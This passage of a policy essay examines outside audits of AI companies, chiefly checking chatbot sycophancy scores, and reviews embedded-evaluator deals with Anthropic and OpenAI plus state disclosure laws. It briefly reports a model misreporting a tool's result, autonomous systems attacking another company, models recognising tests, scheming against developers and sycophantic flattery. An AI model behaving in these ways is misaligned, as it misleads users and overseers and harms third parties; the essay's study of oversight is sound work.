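*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model messages and read its replies. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the company's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The paper argues that replies alone can mislead auditors, who can't try every message and can't see why a model failed. An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out behavior that ordinary tests miss.

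Suppose a companion chatbot company files an average sycophancy score of 0.3. A user could only take the number on trust, but a reviewer with full access could:

- rebuild the trait vector from the company's prompts and see whether the score still comes to 0.3
- run neutral conversations to find out where zero should fall
- have people rate a sample of replies and check whether high scores go with flattery
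- read the training records to see whether the company trained the chatbot to lower its score.

Rating the replies matters most, since neither MIT study did it.

Companies worry that such access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggested several safeguards, including having auditors work on the company's premises, which some auditors now do.

The argument for access has also broadened since 2024. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. It points out that a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally, that safety depends partly on the developer's procedures, and that models may recognize tests. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems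 on Hugging Face, an AI company. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

The timing matters less for flattery, which mostly harms people after a chatbot's release. But a reviewer who had known that the GPT-4o update was trained with rewards based on users' thumbs-up ratings could have asked for a sycophancy test.

### What developers already report

Some developers already publish findings about their models' internal activity in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes cases in which the model reported the answer it expected instead of the one a software tool had returned. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it had worked out its own answer in advance and reported that one. The finding helped explain the fault but did not stop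 the release.

A regulator could require something similar for sycophancy. But a company that writes its own report chooses what to investigate and how to describe it, so someone else needs to check the work. Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show what an outside reviewer can catch, although neither was about activations.

The first concerned Anthropic's argument, based partly on a survey about how people used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and that the survey was weak evidence even apart from this error. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

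The second review compared the public and private versions of the same report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

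A sycophancy filing could mislead in the same way. A company could accurately describe a score of 0.49 as "below the legal limit of 0.5", but a reviewer who saw the margin of error would know that the actual score might be above the limit.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, Anthropic wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

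Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

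These terms give METR more freedom than it had before. METR staff wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though Anthropic removed nothing.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organizations, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

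- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
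- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside models during training.

In technical terms, Goodfire's work is the closest to checking an activation score. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic does. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists further limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant them any extra access they request.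 Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and it expects to deepen the relationships.

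None of the published plans mentions sycophancy. They focus on models that might deceive their developers or escape control, so a regulator who wanted a reviewer to check for sycophancy would have to request that check. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a separate category for behavioral flaws, including those that affect users' wellbeing, which suggests that evaluators could do this.

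### Which laws could carry a filing

All the autumn agreements are voluntary. Three states have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information, and their legislatures could add activation scores to the required disclosures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also requires them to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, rather than to the public. These summaries are already a form of disclosure to experts, but they don't cover flattery by chatbots.

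New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

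The Illinois law looks like the best fit because an auditor who is already examining a company's models could check a sycophancy score too. But all three laws address severe risks. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people to make bad decisions, one at a time, would not meet that definition.

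The laws would also miss many of the companies that matter most here. A company that runs a companion app on a rented model is not a frontier developer, however many people use the app. The model's supplier might be covered, but its filing would describe only the underlying model.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers the right companies and will require them to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on crisis referrals from July 2027. Adding a sycophancy measure to that report might be simpler than extending a law about catastrophes, but the office is unlikely to have staff who can check a trait vector.

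### Can the reviewers be independent?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' staff.

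METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relationships with companies shaped its process and some of its judgments. It has still repeatedly published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic. It is hard to know what else METR might have investigated or written if it had a legal right of access.

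Money can compromise reviewers too. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for assessing the company's research, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. European carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and the arrangement worked poorly. A law could avoid this conflict of interest by charging every company a fee and letting the regulator choose the auditor.

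### Secrecy

Expert filings can also leave out the evidence outsiders need to judge the experts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment, while the redaction categories it announced in October were much narrower. It explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed.

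Disclosing evidence only to auditors and regulators may be tolerable when experts agree on how to measure what is being disclosed. Investors can rely on audited accounts without seeing every invoice because accountants follow common rules. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has no settled methods, so calling this work "auditing" is premature. She wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can help work out the standards.

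Activation scores for sycophancy are at a similar stage. If companies filed them privately now, each might use a different trait vector, and outside researchers could not find the mistakes. A regulator could publish the method, the validation results and each company's score while keeping the model and some test conversations secret. Companies would have less reason to object to this than to disclosing details of their research, since a sycophancy score would reveal little that a competitor could copy.

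### Too few experts

Outside review also takes a lot of skilled work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment, which studied one question at one company, took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. At that rate, reviewing 20 chatbot companies every year would take more than ten full-time staff.

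Checking a sycophancy score should take much less work once the method is standard, because reviewers could use the same software at every company. But they would first have to find out whether the method works. Companies and governments also want the people who can do this for research on cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator might reasonably decide that studying flattery is a poor use of their time. Access also does not make up for weak methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

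A regulator could save experts' time by starting with output-based ratings, which need less specialized skill. It could then call in reviewers with access to activations only when a chatbot did badly or when its results in tests and real use didn't match.

### Losing public pressure

Companies often improve when they have to publish a number, even if few customers read it. Much of that effect would be lost if the number were filed privately. Advocacy groups used banks' mortgage figures to embarrass the banks, and journalists tested Apple's privacy labels, but neither could do the same with a private filing.

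The filing would work only if the people who read it could act on it. A regulator who received a worrying score but could not demand changes would be in much the same position as the testers OpenAI overruled when they raised doubts about GPT-4o. A regulator who could order a retest, require the chatbot to be franker by default, or delay an update would have less need for public pressure.

Confidentiality may make companies more willing to look for problems and describe them fully, because competitors couldn't use the results in advertisements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A law could set a fixed delay, say 60 days, after which the regulator would publish the score and state whether the company had fixed the problem. This would give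 the company time to make the chatbot franker and a reason to do so.
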